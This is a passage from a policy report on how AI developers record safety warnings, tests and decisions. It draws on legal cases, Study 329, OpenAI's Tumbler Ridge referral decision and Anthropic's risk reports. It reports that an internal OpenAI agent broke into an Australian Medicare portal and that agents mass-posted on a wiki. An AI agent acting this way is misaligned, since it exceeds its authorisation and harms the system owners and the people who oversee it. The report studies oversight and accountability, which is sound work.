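Its three legal examples offer mixed support. One is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a case about a Ford Pinto that caught fire in a crash, killing the driver and badly burning a boy. Ford's crash tests had exposed the weakness of the fuel tank, and its engineers had priced improvements at a few dollars a car. Records of this work helped the victims win punitive damages, but they had not stopped Ford from selling the car.

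Another example is the settlement after the Grenfell Tower fire in London, which killed 72 people. The post emphasizes fire-safety warnings found during discovery, but residents had published some of their warnings on a blog before the fire, and the building's managers had not acted on them. The post also describes *Hardwick v. 3M*, a lawsuit over long-lasting industrial chemicals, as a defeat for 3M, but in November 2023 an appeals court ordered the case dismissed because Hardwick could not show which manufacturers' chemicals were in his blood.

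These cases show that written warnings can be expensive for a company after someone has been hurt. The post needs to show that companies foresee the expense and change course, but it offers no evidence of this. Companies that took precautions after a warning seldom appear in court reports, so a list of lawsuits would miss them. A better test would follow written warnings inside several companies and compare how the companies responded to them and to similar warnings given aloud.

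A railway engineer who read the post also objected that fear of such emails leads companies to adopt precautions whose drawbacks far outweigh their benefits, such as train horns that manufacturers had made louder for everyone living near the line. An AI developer might similarly spend weeks on extra tests for a trivial risk because someone had mentioned it in writing.

Another reader argued that an email adds little if the employee is willing to testify. In this reader's view, the company would probably not deny the conversation, because its lawyers would then have to explain why its policy discouraged written records. Others replied that managers would say they did not recall, and that whistleblowers keep copies for this reason. Their view fits better with what is known about memory, since three years after the release the executives may honestly remember the tester as less worried than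 she was.

Several readers worried about speculation in the records. Engineers guess at many possible failures, and a lawyer can make an idle guess look like a serious warning. The company may then settle a weak claim because winning would cost more. A company can reduce this risk by answering warnings. If the head of safety replies that the team checked the concern on Thursday and found nothing, and links to the test, the exchange becomes evidence that the company took care.

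The post also tells employees that they may have legal recourse if the company retaliates. Whether they do depends on where they work and what they wrote, and even California's protection may not cover a request for a better test. An employee who ignores her company's communication policy could be fired and then lose a retaliation suit.

A written warning is therefore most likely to change a decision if a named person must answer it before the release, which is also the rule that suits warnings in an AI agent's log. Under that rule, the executives would have had to consider the tester's request, whether or not they were thinking about lawsuits.

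### Should AI safety reports have a shield?

The best case for a new shield is for reports of near misses. Suppose a developer finds that a grading error nearly hid a dangerous ability, or that its monitoring failed for a week without anyone getting hurt. Other developers could check for the same fault if they knew about it, but the developer has little reason to tell them, and California's incident-reporting duty would not cover most near misses. Protecting reports made to a shared body could make such warnings more common.

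The hospital model would need changes because only a handful of companies train frontier models. Thousands of hospitals can contribute reports without revealing who made a mistake, but rival AI developers could probably guess which company had written an anonymous report. A shield could also deprive injured people of the evidence they need to prove what the company knew, and so remove the pressure that the 6D argument relies on. Since the evidence that shields increase reporting is weak, legislators should keep any shield as narrow as possible.

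| Material | Protect it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test results, logs and original messages | No | They are the basic evidence of what happened and what people knew |
| Decision record for a release, including objections | No | Directors, regulators and courts need the reasons |
| Reports that a law or the company's safety framework requires | No | Otherwise a company could hide them by sending a copy to the shared body |
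| Voluntary near-miss report written for the shared body | Yes | Without protection, the company may never write it |
| The shared body's analysis | Yes, but publish the lessons | Developers need the findings more than the company's name |

The statute should state explicitly that the shield does not cover records required by state law, or developers will repeat the legal fights in Kentucky and Florida. Regulators and auditors should be able to read the protected reports even though opponents in a lawsuit cannot. A company should lose the protection if it quotes its own reports selectively in its defence.

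It is better to exclude the underlying facts from a near-miss report's protection from the start than to lift the protection after a catastrophe. A victim could then prove what happened without the report. If a catastrophe ended the protection, a developer's lawyers would advise staff to write as if it did not exist, because a catastrophe is the case they worry about most.

Delaying publication may be enough to keep some discussions candid. The Federal Reserve waits five years before it publishes its transcripts, and clinical trials keep some committee minutes sealed until the trial is over. A developer could similarly let an outside reviewer read the notes of a release meeting immediately if the reviewer agrees not to publish them for a fixed period. That agreement would not bind a court, so a company worried mainly about lawsuits would still want statutory protection for the notes.

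Legislators should pass any shield for a limited term and, before it begins, collect figures on how many near misses each developer recorded internally, how many it shared, and whether any other developer changed anything as a result. Congress did not build a before-and-after comparison into the hospital Act, which is one reason it is still hard to say whether that Act worked.

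## Clinical trial records and Study 329

Drug companies must keep trial records that outsiders can check, because regulators rely on the results when deciding whether to approve a drug. An inspector who arrives years later should be able to work out what happened to each patient and whether the company analysed the results as planned. A well-known failure of this system is Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers. Other researchers used the surviving records to reject the trial's published conclusion 14 years after the paper appeared.

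### What an inspector must be able to reconstruct

The main international standard is the *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2025), known as E6(R3), from ICH, a council through which regulators and the drug industry agree on common rules. It took effect in the European Union in July 2025, according to *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*, a page from the EU's medicines regulator, EMA. In the United States it is guidance, and the binding rules are in federal regulations.

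Before the first patient joins, the company running the trial (the sponsor) finalises a protocol that sets out who may take part, what treatment they get, what the researchers will measure and how they will analyse it. If the sponsor later changes the plan, it writes a dated amendment. An inspector can then compare what staff did on any given day with the version in force that day.

A source record is where someone first recorded a fact, such as a hospital chart or a laboratory printout. Staff copy the relevant facts onto a case report form, which feeds the sponsor's database. Each copy can introduce errors, so ICH tells trial sites to avoid unnecessary copying and to explain any difference between the source and the reported data. Staff also log deviations from the protocol, and the sponsor sets criteria for identifying the important ones, which could affect patients' safety or the reliability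 of the results. The protocol, amendments, approvals, consent forms and drug supply records go into a file of essential records. Each site must tell the sponsor who is responsible for its file, including when an investigator leaves.

ICH requires source records to be "attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original, accurate and complete". Suppose a nurse measures a patient's blood pressure. Her entry is attributable if it shows that she made it, legible if a stranger can read it years later, and contemporaneous if she wrote it when she took the reading. It is original if it is her first note of the reading, and accurate if it matches the machine. The record is complete only if she also kept the unusual reading she took a minute earlier. If she corrects a figure, the old one must remain visible, and an audit trail, a log of every change, shows who altered it and when.

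American regulations require sponsors and investigators to keep trial records for two years after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the drug for the use they tested. If the FDA never approves it, they must keep the records for two years after the research ends and the FDA is notified. The EU requires sponsors to keep a trial's main file for at least 25 years. A separate American rule, known as Part 11, requires software to record the date and time whenever someone creates, changes or deletes an electronic record, although the FDA has enforced that requirement with some discretion since 2003. Part 11 also requires an electronic signature to show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review or approval. AI developers could easily record what each signature means too. Otherwise, people may not remember years later whether an executive who signed a test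 report was confirming that she had read it or approving the release.

### The 2001 paper

Between 1994 and 1997 SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), enrolled 275 depressed adolescents at 12 centres in the United States and Canada. For eight weeks each patient took paroxetine (which the company sold as Paxil), the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo. The protocol named two main outcomes, both based on the Hamilton scale, on which a higher score means worse depression. They were the average fall in patients' scores and the share of patients who responded, meaning that their score fell by at least half or ended at 8 or below.

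Keller, Ryan and colleagues (2001) concluded in *Efficacy of Paroxetine in the Treatment of Adolescent Major Depression* that the drug was "generally well tolerated and effective". They reported eight measures of depression, and paroxetine did significantly better than placebo on four of them. Those four did not include either of the protocol's main outcomes, which had p-values of 0.13 and 0.11 in the paper's results table. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the drug made no difference, and researchers conventionally treat 0.05 or less as significant.

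The text nevertheless listed response, "i.e., primary outcome measure", among the successes. That result counted only patients who ended at 8 or below, although the protocol's definition also included those whose scores had fallen by half. A reader could have caught this in 2001 by comparing the paper's methods section with its table.

### The lawsuits

A 1998 company memo, leaked in 2004, advised managing the release of trial data to "minimize any potential negative commercial impact". New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK for fraud in June 2004. GSK settled that year for $2.5 million and agreed to publish summaries of its trials. According to the medical journal CMAJ, the summaries had to mention changes of method made during a trial and trials that stopped early. A GSK spokeswoman told CBS News that the company had already released the data through posters, letters to doctors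 and meetings, and was settling to avoid the cost of litigation.

Documents released in litigation also showed how the paper was written. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on ghostwriting in medicine, a writer at a medical communications company produced every draft from a summary of the trial report, with limited input from the named authors. They thank her in the paper for "editorial assistance". Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) notes that the authors deny the paper was ghostwritten.

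In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil charges, some of them about Paxil. The Department of Justice alleged that GSK had helped prepare and distribute a misleading article about the trial, and had not made available data from two other studies in which Paxil failed to work in young patients.

### The 2015 reanalysis

In 2013 a group of researchers asked drug companies to publish or correct trials that they had abandoned or misreported, and proposed that independent teams do it if the companies would not. GSK declined to correct Study 329, saying the 2001 paper reflected the "honestly-held views" of its authors, but after negotiation it gave one such team access to the patients' case report forms. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015), published in the medical journal *The BMJ*, reanalysed the trial according to its original protocol.

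| Measure | 2001 paper: paroxetine v placebo | 2015 reanalysis: paroxetine v placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in Hamilton score (main outcome) | 10.7 v 9.1 points; p = 0.13 | 10.7 v 9.1 points; p = 0.20 across all three groups |
| Patients who responded, as the protocol defined it (main outcome) | 66.7% v 55.2%; p = 0.11 | 66.7% v 55.2%; p = 0.27 across all three groups |
| Patients who ended at 8 or below | 63.3% v 46.0%; p = 0.02 | Left out, because it was not in the protocol |
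| Adverse events | 265 v 207 | 481 v 330 |
| Patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour | 5 v 1 | 11 v 2, one of the two only possible |

The two analyses agree on how much patients improved but differ on which results should count. The gap between paroxetine and placebo was 1.6 points, less than the four points the protocol had set as large enough to matter to patients. Imipramine did no better than placebo in either analysis.

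All four of the paper's significant results came from measures that were not in the protocol. In its internal trial report, the company attributed these measures to an analysis plan written about two months before anyone learned which patients had taken which drug. If that plan exists with a reliable date, the company did not choose the measures after seeing which ones favoured paroxetine, but it still broke the protocol's rule that changes need a formal amendment. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for the plan and never received it.

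The 2001 paper reported fewer harms than the reanalysis for several reasons. It listed only side effects that at least 5% of patients in a group had experienced. The company's coding system recorded suicidal thoughts and acts as "emotional lability", and the paper grouped psychiatric problems with headaches and dizziness, which were common in every group. Staff had also failed to copy some events from the case forms into the company's tables. The reanalysis checked the forms of 31 paroxetine patients and found 23 such events, in addition to the 481 in the table. Part of the gap arose because the reanalysis also counted events that happened while patients were coming off the drugs.

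Some of the reanalysis team had ties to lawsuits against GSK. One member had been an expert witness for plaintiffs, and a law firm had paid another to analyse company documents. These ties hardly affect the efficacy finding, since the team's figures match the company's own. They matter more for the harm counts, which depend on judgement. Le Noury and colleagues acknowledge that different decisions about a few patients would change the numbers. But the company's internal report counted seven suicidal or self-injuring patients on paroxetine and one on placebo, so all three counts are higher for paroxetine than for placebo.

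### What the reanalysis could not recover

The case forms ran to about 77,000 pages, and GSK made them available only through a remote computer screen that displayed one page at a time. Researchers couldn't print, annotate or sort them. The work was so slow that the team examined the forms of only 93 of the 275 patients, which took about a thousand hours. They concentrated on patients who had left the trial early or become suicidal. At least 1,000 pages were missing from those 93 forms. One form contained a sheet noting, without explanation, that pages 114 to 223 were missing.

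The analysis plan was missing, and the team found no scientific reason for the company's changes to its secondary outcomes, some of which it made after learning which treatment each patient had received. The team also could not establish how many teenagers the centres had considered by telephone before inviting some for assessment. It doubted some of the recorded reasons for leaving the trial, including "lack of efficacy" for six placebo patients whose scores had improved enough to count as a response.

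The reanalysis team could repeat the efficacy analysis using the protocol and the company's trial report and data. For the harm analysis, they needed the case report forms, because some adverse events were recorded only there. Under the US minimum retention period, GSK could probably have destroyed those forms years before anyone asked for them in 2013.

Keeping good records did not correct the published paper. The journal attached a warning to it, called an expression of concern, in September 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued to force a retraction. A judge dismissed the lawsuit in March 2026 because the lawyer lacked standing, and the journal's own review was still open then (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil 'Study 329'*, 2026). In a similar dispute, Kennedy argues from FDA documents that a leading psychiatry journal published a depression trial as a success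 after the agency had judged it a failure (*The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative*, newsletter post, November 2026).

### How monitoring committees stay candid

Someone has to check a trial's results while it is running, in case the drug is harming patients. But if the sponsor or the trial's doctors saw those results, they might recruit or treat patients differently. Many large trials therefore have a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians. ICH lets the sponsor decide whether to have one, but says any committee whose work could affect safety or the reliability of the results should have written procedures, manage its members' conflicts of interest and document its decisions.

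FDA guidance from 2006 describes how a trial's data monitoring committee usually meets. The sponsor's staff can attend an open session on matters such as recruitment and missing data. In the closed session, the members and the statistician who prepared the figures compare the treatment groups. The committee keeps separate minutes of each session, and the sponsor doesn't see the closed minutes until the trial ends, when the FDA can also ask for them. After each meeting, the committee sends the sponsor a written recommendation to continue, change or stop the trial, normally without the results it is based on.

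A committee member can therefore say during the trial that she suspects the drug causes heart attacks without alarming every doctor involved, and the sponsor can read her remark once the trial is over. The minutes are sealed mainly to keep early results from biasing the trial, so any gain in candour is a side benefit. The seal is not a legal privilege, and a court could order the committee to hand over its minutes.

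ICH makes a similar compromise for the sponsor's internal audits. It says regulators should not routinely ask for audit reports, "to preserve the independence and value of the audit function", but can ask when they suspect serious violations or during legal proceedings. Inspectors can always see the underlying trial records, so a sponsor can criticize itself frankly in an audit without being able to hide what happened.

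An AI developer could have a small panel, including at least one outsider, review its biological test in the same way. The executives would attend the open session, and the panel would then question the testers without them. Before the release decision, the panel would send the executives a signed recommendation. If it advised waiting two weeks, the executives could still release the model on Friday, but they would be acting against written advice, and the tester would not have had to confront them alone. The closed minutes of a trial can be unsealed when the trial ends, but a release has no natural end, so the developer should fix a date in advance, perhaps a year later.

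### Applying the method to a dangerous-capability test

Most of the records of a drug trial have a direct equivalent in the biological test from the Friday case.

| Drug trial | Biological test | What a later reader could check |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol with main outcomes | Dated plan with the threshold, the scoring method and the number of questions or participants | Whether the team moved the threshold after seeing the score |
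| Drug batch and dose | Exact model version, its settings, and whether safety filters were on | Whether the company released the model it had tested |
| Treatment instructions | Prompts, tools such as web search, and attempts allowed per question | Whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the ability |
| Patients who withdrew | Crashed runs, refusals and discarded answers, with reasons | Whether the exclusions lowered the score |
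| Amendments and deviations | Each change, its date, who approved it and what results they had seen | Whether the results influenced the change |
| Record of who knew which patients took which drug | List of who saw scores, and when | Whether someone who wanted the release could influence the grading |

The threshold needs as much care as Study 329's definition of response. Suppose the plan treats the model as dangerous if novices using it either complete most of the steps towards a weapon or solve the hardest one. If the report later mentions only the first condition, it will have made the same change as the 2001 paper. The plan should also state what the company will do if the result is inconclusive. The executives in the Friday case decided this after seeing the score, with a launch date approaching.

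Study 329 also provides a good example of a change made midway. Recruitment was slow and the placebo supplies were passing their expiry date, so the sponsor checked how much the scores of 189 patients varied, without learning which treatment each had received. The scores varied less than expected, so a smaller trial would be enough, and the sponsor amended the protocol accordingly. A developer that runs short of time and has to cut its test from 500 questions to 300 can likewise amend its plan, provided it records the change before anyone compares the scores with the threshold.

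A drug company usually hopes its trial will find an effect, and a sloppy trial makes that harder. An AI developer usually hopes to find no dangerous ability, so a sloppy test makes the result it wants more likely. Weak prompts lower a model's score, and so does counting crashed runs as wrong answers. A test with too few questions may be unable to distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one. The handling of paroxetine's side effects in Study 329 is a closer parallel. The authors and GSK discounted bad results because the difference from placebo was not statistically significant, though the trial's size had been chosen to detect an improvement in depression, not rare harms.

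The test plan should state the smallest improvement in a novice's performance that the test could reliably detect. Study 329's protocol did this for depression scores, aiming for an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference. Without such a figure, a reader can't tell whether "no significant uplift" means that the model is safe or that the test was too small.

### Where the comparison fails

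Paroxetine was the same chemical in 2015 as in 1994, but developers may adjust an AI model after testing it and keep changing its training and filters after release. The record therefore has to identify the exact version tested, for example with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. For each later change, the record also has to state whether the team repeated the test and, if not, why, because the original results may apply only to a version that is no longer in use.

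Frontier models don't need a license before release, so poor test records don't keep them off the market. Drug regulators can inspect a trial site's source records, while the state AI laws mostly provide for summaries. Licensing has limits too. The FDA never approved Paxil for patients under 18, but doctors could still prescribe it to them, and the 2001 paper gave them a reason to. A developer's published account of its tests can mislead users and officials in the same way, whether or not a regulator has seen the data.

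AI development also moves faster than clinical research. Study 329 took seven years from the first patient to the published paper, while the developer in the Friday case thought two more weeks was too long. A plan the size of a drug protocol would be out of date before anyone approved it. A one- or two-page plan would cover the threshold, the method and the rule for inconclusive results, and the testing software can log versions, prompts and failed runs automatically. ICH asks for record keeping in proportion to a trial's risks.

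The hardest problem is that the records may be dangerous. Trial sponsors can remove patients' names and share the rest, but the questions and answers from a biological test may contain the instructions the company is trying to keep from the public. The company has to restrict access, but restrictions can obstruct a review, as GSK's remote screen did. The on-site reading and limited note-taking that Illinois allows could likewise leave an auditor able to check only a fraction of the answers. A secure room where reviewers can search the full set, compare runs side by side and keep their notes on site would protect the content while keeping the review feasible.

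## Decisions not to alert the authorities: Tumbler Ridge and the Medicare breach

When a company decides not to call the police, or to wait before telling a government about a breach, the only record of its reasons may be a few messages. OpenAI has had to account for two such decisions. In June 2025 it chose not to tell Canadian police about a ChatGPT user who later committed a mass shooting. By August 2026 it had documented a break-in by one of its AI agents at an Australian government data portal, but it did not notify the government until September.

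### The banned account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in the town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. The company's fullest explanation is a letter to Canada's AI minister from Ann O'Leary, a vice president. O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system detected the account and that people then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold".

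OpenAI described its reasoning a little differently to CBS News that month, saying it had concluded that the account posed no credible risk of serious physical harm. The difference may come only from the broadcaster's paraphrase. But if the reviewers believed the user might hurt someone, though not soon, the letter would be accurate and the statement to CBS would not. OpenAI gave both descriptions after the shooting. A two-line note from June 2025 would establish which test the reviewers applied.

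The people suing OpenAI give another account of the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports their allegation that the company's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Lawsuits filed in April allege that OpenAI rejected this advice because it wanted to protect its reputation. Thirty more complaints, filed on 2 September, blame the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy. One of them alleges that the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him made the decision and that Sam Altman ratified it. The complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", which means the plaintiff believes it but has no direct knowledge of it.

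Jason Kwon, who was OpenAI's senior lawyer during the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo and is now its chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and denied that public relations had played any part. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon doesn't name the person who made the decision or say what the investigators had recommended. No court has decided which account is right.

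### The lawsuits and the chat logs

Victims' families and witnesses have sued OpenAI in two countries. Fortune (2026) reported that the parents of a critically wounded girl filed a claim in British Columbia's Supreme Court in March 2026. Seven families sued in April, and 30 people who had been at the school during the attack sued in San Francisco in September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the September lawsuits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province has since sued as well.

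On 19 November OpenAI asked the judge in California to dismiss the lawsuits and keep the shooter's chat logs sealed. It argued that the First Amendment should protect conversations with AI as it protects books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The judge appears not to have ruled on dismissal by early December.

On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the shooter's ChatGPT logs be released five days later, as The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. She redacted only the passages about weapons and gave the parties 14 days to meet about a proposal for sealing them. OpenAI had cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law as reasons for sealing the logs, but neither the RCMP nor the province had asked her to seal anything,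 and the province opposed sealing. OpenAI also failed to show that a US statute restricting the disclosure of electronic communications applies to ChatGPT.

The logs should help outsiders judge what the reviewers could have seen in June 2025, provided readers exclude anything from a second account that the user opened after the ban. OpenAI says it discovered that account only after the police had named her. The logs won't show who at OpenAI read them, what those people recommended or who made the final decision. To learn that, the plaintiffs would need the company's internal messages and review notes.

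OpenAI may claim privilege over some of those messages because its legal department helps set the standards for referrals, but that claim would be weak for an investigator's opinion that a user was dangerous.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner is also seeking documents related to the shooting. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the commissioner's order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

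### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible, with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. A user may now meet the criteria without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She added that if OpenAI discovered the account today, it would refer it to the police. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who come back. Altman later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

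In a letter written 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary dated the work with the experts to "several months ago", so OpenAI had probably begun to loosen its criteria before the attack. She did not mention anyone going back to the accounts that reviewers had decided not to refer under the old criteria.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November.

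| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally, after reviewing billions of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
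| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the breach |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |

OpenAI took 83 days to notify the agency. For up to 54 of those days it apparently didn't know what its agent had done, which was a failure of monitoring. For at least the last 29, it knew. *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026) reports how Kwon explained this second part of the delay to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October. He said the company had "wanted to understand more of the facts" and had since learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

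OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records. It called the problem a "security vulnerability" and offered to brief the agency. Agency staff handled the email as they would a stranger's tip about a software flaw. A better record of the notification would have included the name of an official who had acknowledged it. Kwon told the inquiry that the company would make sure to use the right channels in future.

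Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long, according to The Associated Press' *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and is considering whether the breach broke Australian law. It may also require companies to report such incidents, a requirement that OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome. OpenAI admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better.

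Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written to it. For at least those 29 days, the company alone therefore controlled the timing of the disclosure. No American law set a deadline for telling the victims of such an incident. The papers given to parliament are government files, so they contain little about what OpenAI's staff said to each other in August.

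### Threshold, decider, reasons and review

| | Tumbler Ridge account | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Written threshold | OpenAI refers to criteria requiring credible and imminent planning; the wording from June 2025 is not public | None public in August 2026; OpenAI promised a disclosure framework the next month |
| Named decider | Disputed | Not public |
| Recorded reasons | OpenAI gave its reason publicly after the shooting; any note from the time is not public | Security staff documented the breach by 12 August; Kwon gave the reason for waiting in October |
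| Date for a second look | None known | None known |

OpenAI had a clearer rule for dangerous users than for its own agents. It promised a disclosure framework after another incident, in which agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI had treated the episode as another instance of misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend. It had handled an earlier breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, as an ordinary security incident. The label an employee gives an event can therefore determine whether outsiders hear about it, so the record should include the label and the reason for it. It isn't clear which label the Medicare breach received in August.

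The lack of a named decision-maker has caused the most obvious harm. Lehane is not a defendant, but the plaintiffs have publicly accused him of overruling the investigators. A dated entry naming the decision-maker would let OpenAI quickly rebut the accusation if Kwon is right, or would prove it if the plaintiffs are right.

The reasons for both decisions were also valid only for a limited time. "Not imminent" is a judgement about the next few days or weeks, so in June 2025 it didn't cover the following February. Similarly, a company can't gather facts indefinitely without telling the portal's owner about the breach. A reviewer who closes a case because the danger isn't imminent should set a date to review it again. A security team that waits for more facts should list the ones it needs and set a date to notify the victim even if it doesn't have them.

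Reviewing the Canadian user's case again would have been difficult, because the ban cut off OpenAI's best source of information about her. The record would have needed to list other things to check, such as whether she had opened another account. OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who returned, but it missed her second account.

### How the outcome changes the record

People who know an outcome tend to think they could have predicted it, a tendency called hindsight bias. A juror who reads that an account showed no "credible and imminent planning" already knows that the user killed eight people. If the reviewer wrote anything, she did so before the killings, when the account was one of many.

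Lawsuits also tend to arise from the worst cases. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that reviewers decide against calling the police about 2,000 worrying accounts in a year, and two of the users later hurt someone. Nobody sues over the other 1,998, so a court sees only the reviewers' two mistakes. If the reviewers had referred all 2,000, they would have reported 1,998 people to the police who were not going to hurt anyone. O'Leary made a version of this point when she wrote that OpenAI has to protect its users' privacy as well as public safety.

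An investigator who writes "credible, but not imminent" therefore takes a risk that a colleague who writes nothing avoids. The chilling effect is probably strongest for decisions not to act, because the lack of a record rarely looks odd at the time.

### A log of similar cases

A company can most convincingly defend a decision against criticism made in hindsight by showing the other cases it decided under the same rule. A log would need only a line or two per case, giving the date, the version of the criteria, what the reviewers saw, what they recommended, who decided, and when someone would look again. A court could then consider the decision alongside the others that reviewers faced that month.

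In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, a log could test the allegation that public relations drove the decision not to alert the police. Suppose it showed that investigators had recommended reporting 50 accounts to the police, and that the same manager had rejected 20 of those recommendations because the user had mentioned no time or place. The June decision would then look like the normal use of a strict rule. If he had rejected only this one, the plaintiffs' allegation would be much more believable.

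A log can also help a company find its own inconsistent decisions before an opponent in court does. In another case involving OpenAI, a plaintiff identified as Doe (2026) declared that the company had deactivated a user's account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, upheld the ban, and reversed it a day later. If that is accurate, OpenAI should be able to say who reversed the ban and what had changed overnight. A manager reading a log of these decisions that week could have asked for both answers while the case was recent.

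The same method would work for incidents. OpenAI has now informed more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour. A list of the dates on which it discovered each case and told the organisation would show whether Australia's wait was typical and whether OpenAI told some victims faster than others.

If a court finds that the company's old threshold for alerting the authorities was unreasonable, a log showing that the company applied it consistently will only be evidence of how often it made the same mistake. A log also gives a false impression of accuracy, because a company rarely learns what became of the people it didn't report. Because the log holds sensitive information about users who may have done nothing wrong, the company should use case numbers instead of names, restrict access and delete entries on a schedule unless a legal hold applies.

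A log of these decisions is most useful when the criteria change. If OpenAI loosened its rule before the shooting, staff could have searched such a log for every account that had narrowly missed the old threshold and reviewed those accounts under the new one. According to O'Leary, this user would have met the new criteria. It is impossible to know whether calling the police at that point would have prevented the attack.

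## Anthropic's 2026 risk reports and METR's reviews

OpenAI's explanation for not calling the Canadian police came only after a mass shooting, and its explanation for the delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach came only when a parliamentary inquiry asked for it. Anthropic promises to publish its reasoning more than once a year, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Since February 2026, its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has required periodic risk reports, in which the company argues that the risk from its models is acceptable. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models, reviewed parts of the first two. Its staff also saw material that Anthropic kept private, so their reviews offer a rare comparison between the company's published safety judgement and its internal one.

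### What the policy makes Anthropic write

Version 3.4 of the policy has been in force since 8 July 2026. Anthropic keeps the earlier versions online, most with marked-up copies of the changes, so a reader can work out which rules applied on a given day.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI, explains the system that began in February. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, covering all the models it has released and any internal ones that could pose significantly more risk. Anthropic must assess the overall risk and how much it adds to the risk that competitors already create, and explain why it decided to continue developing and deploying its models.

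This comes closer to a decision record than the summaries California requires. If Anthropic's executives had made the Friday decision, the next risk report would have to cover the company's reasons for going ahead. But the report might not appear for several months, by which time staff would have forgotten much of the discussion, and it would not have to mention the tester's request.

The February rewrite also changed what happens when Anthropic admits that a model has crossed a threshold. The old policy implied that the company would pause if its safeguards were not ready. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic came to think that this gave it a reason not to declare a threshold crossed. The February version drops the implied pause. At the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, it commits the company only to pursue goals in a public safety roadmap, which it calls "no hard commitments".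 Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. But the change should make the written findings more honest, because a finding now has milder consequences for the company.

Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The February version required outside review of a risk report only if the report covered a model above a very high bar and Anthropic had "significantly redacted" it. A different outside reviewer checks each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures.

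If Anthropic's decision to proceed relies partly on its marginal contribution to risk, the risk report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Under changes Anthropic made in April 2026, the trust can also request an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic must brief the trust regularly and get its approval for the reviewers the company selects. The trust had not requested a review by the time of the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

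Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the trust's main source of influence, its power to elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. A company files an S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. The founders' company will hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

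Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. Since February they have also been able to ask informally whether something would be a breach. Asking informally would suit the tester in the Friday case, who may not know whether releasing the model on an inconclusive score breaks any rule.

Anthropic may not be breaking the law if it violates its Responsible Scaling Policy. It has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its statutory obligations, so California's penalties for breaching a framework probably apply to that document instead.

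### The shortfalls of October 2024

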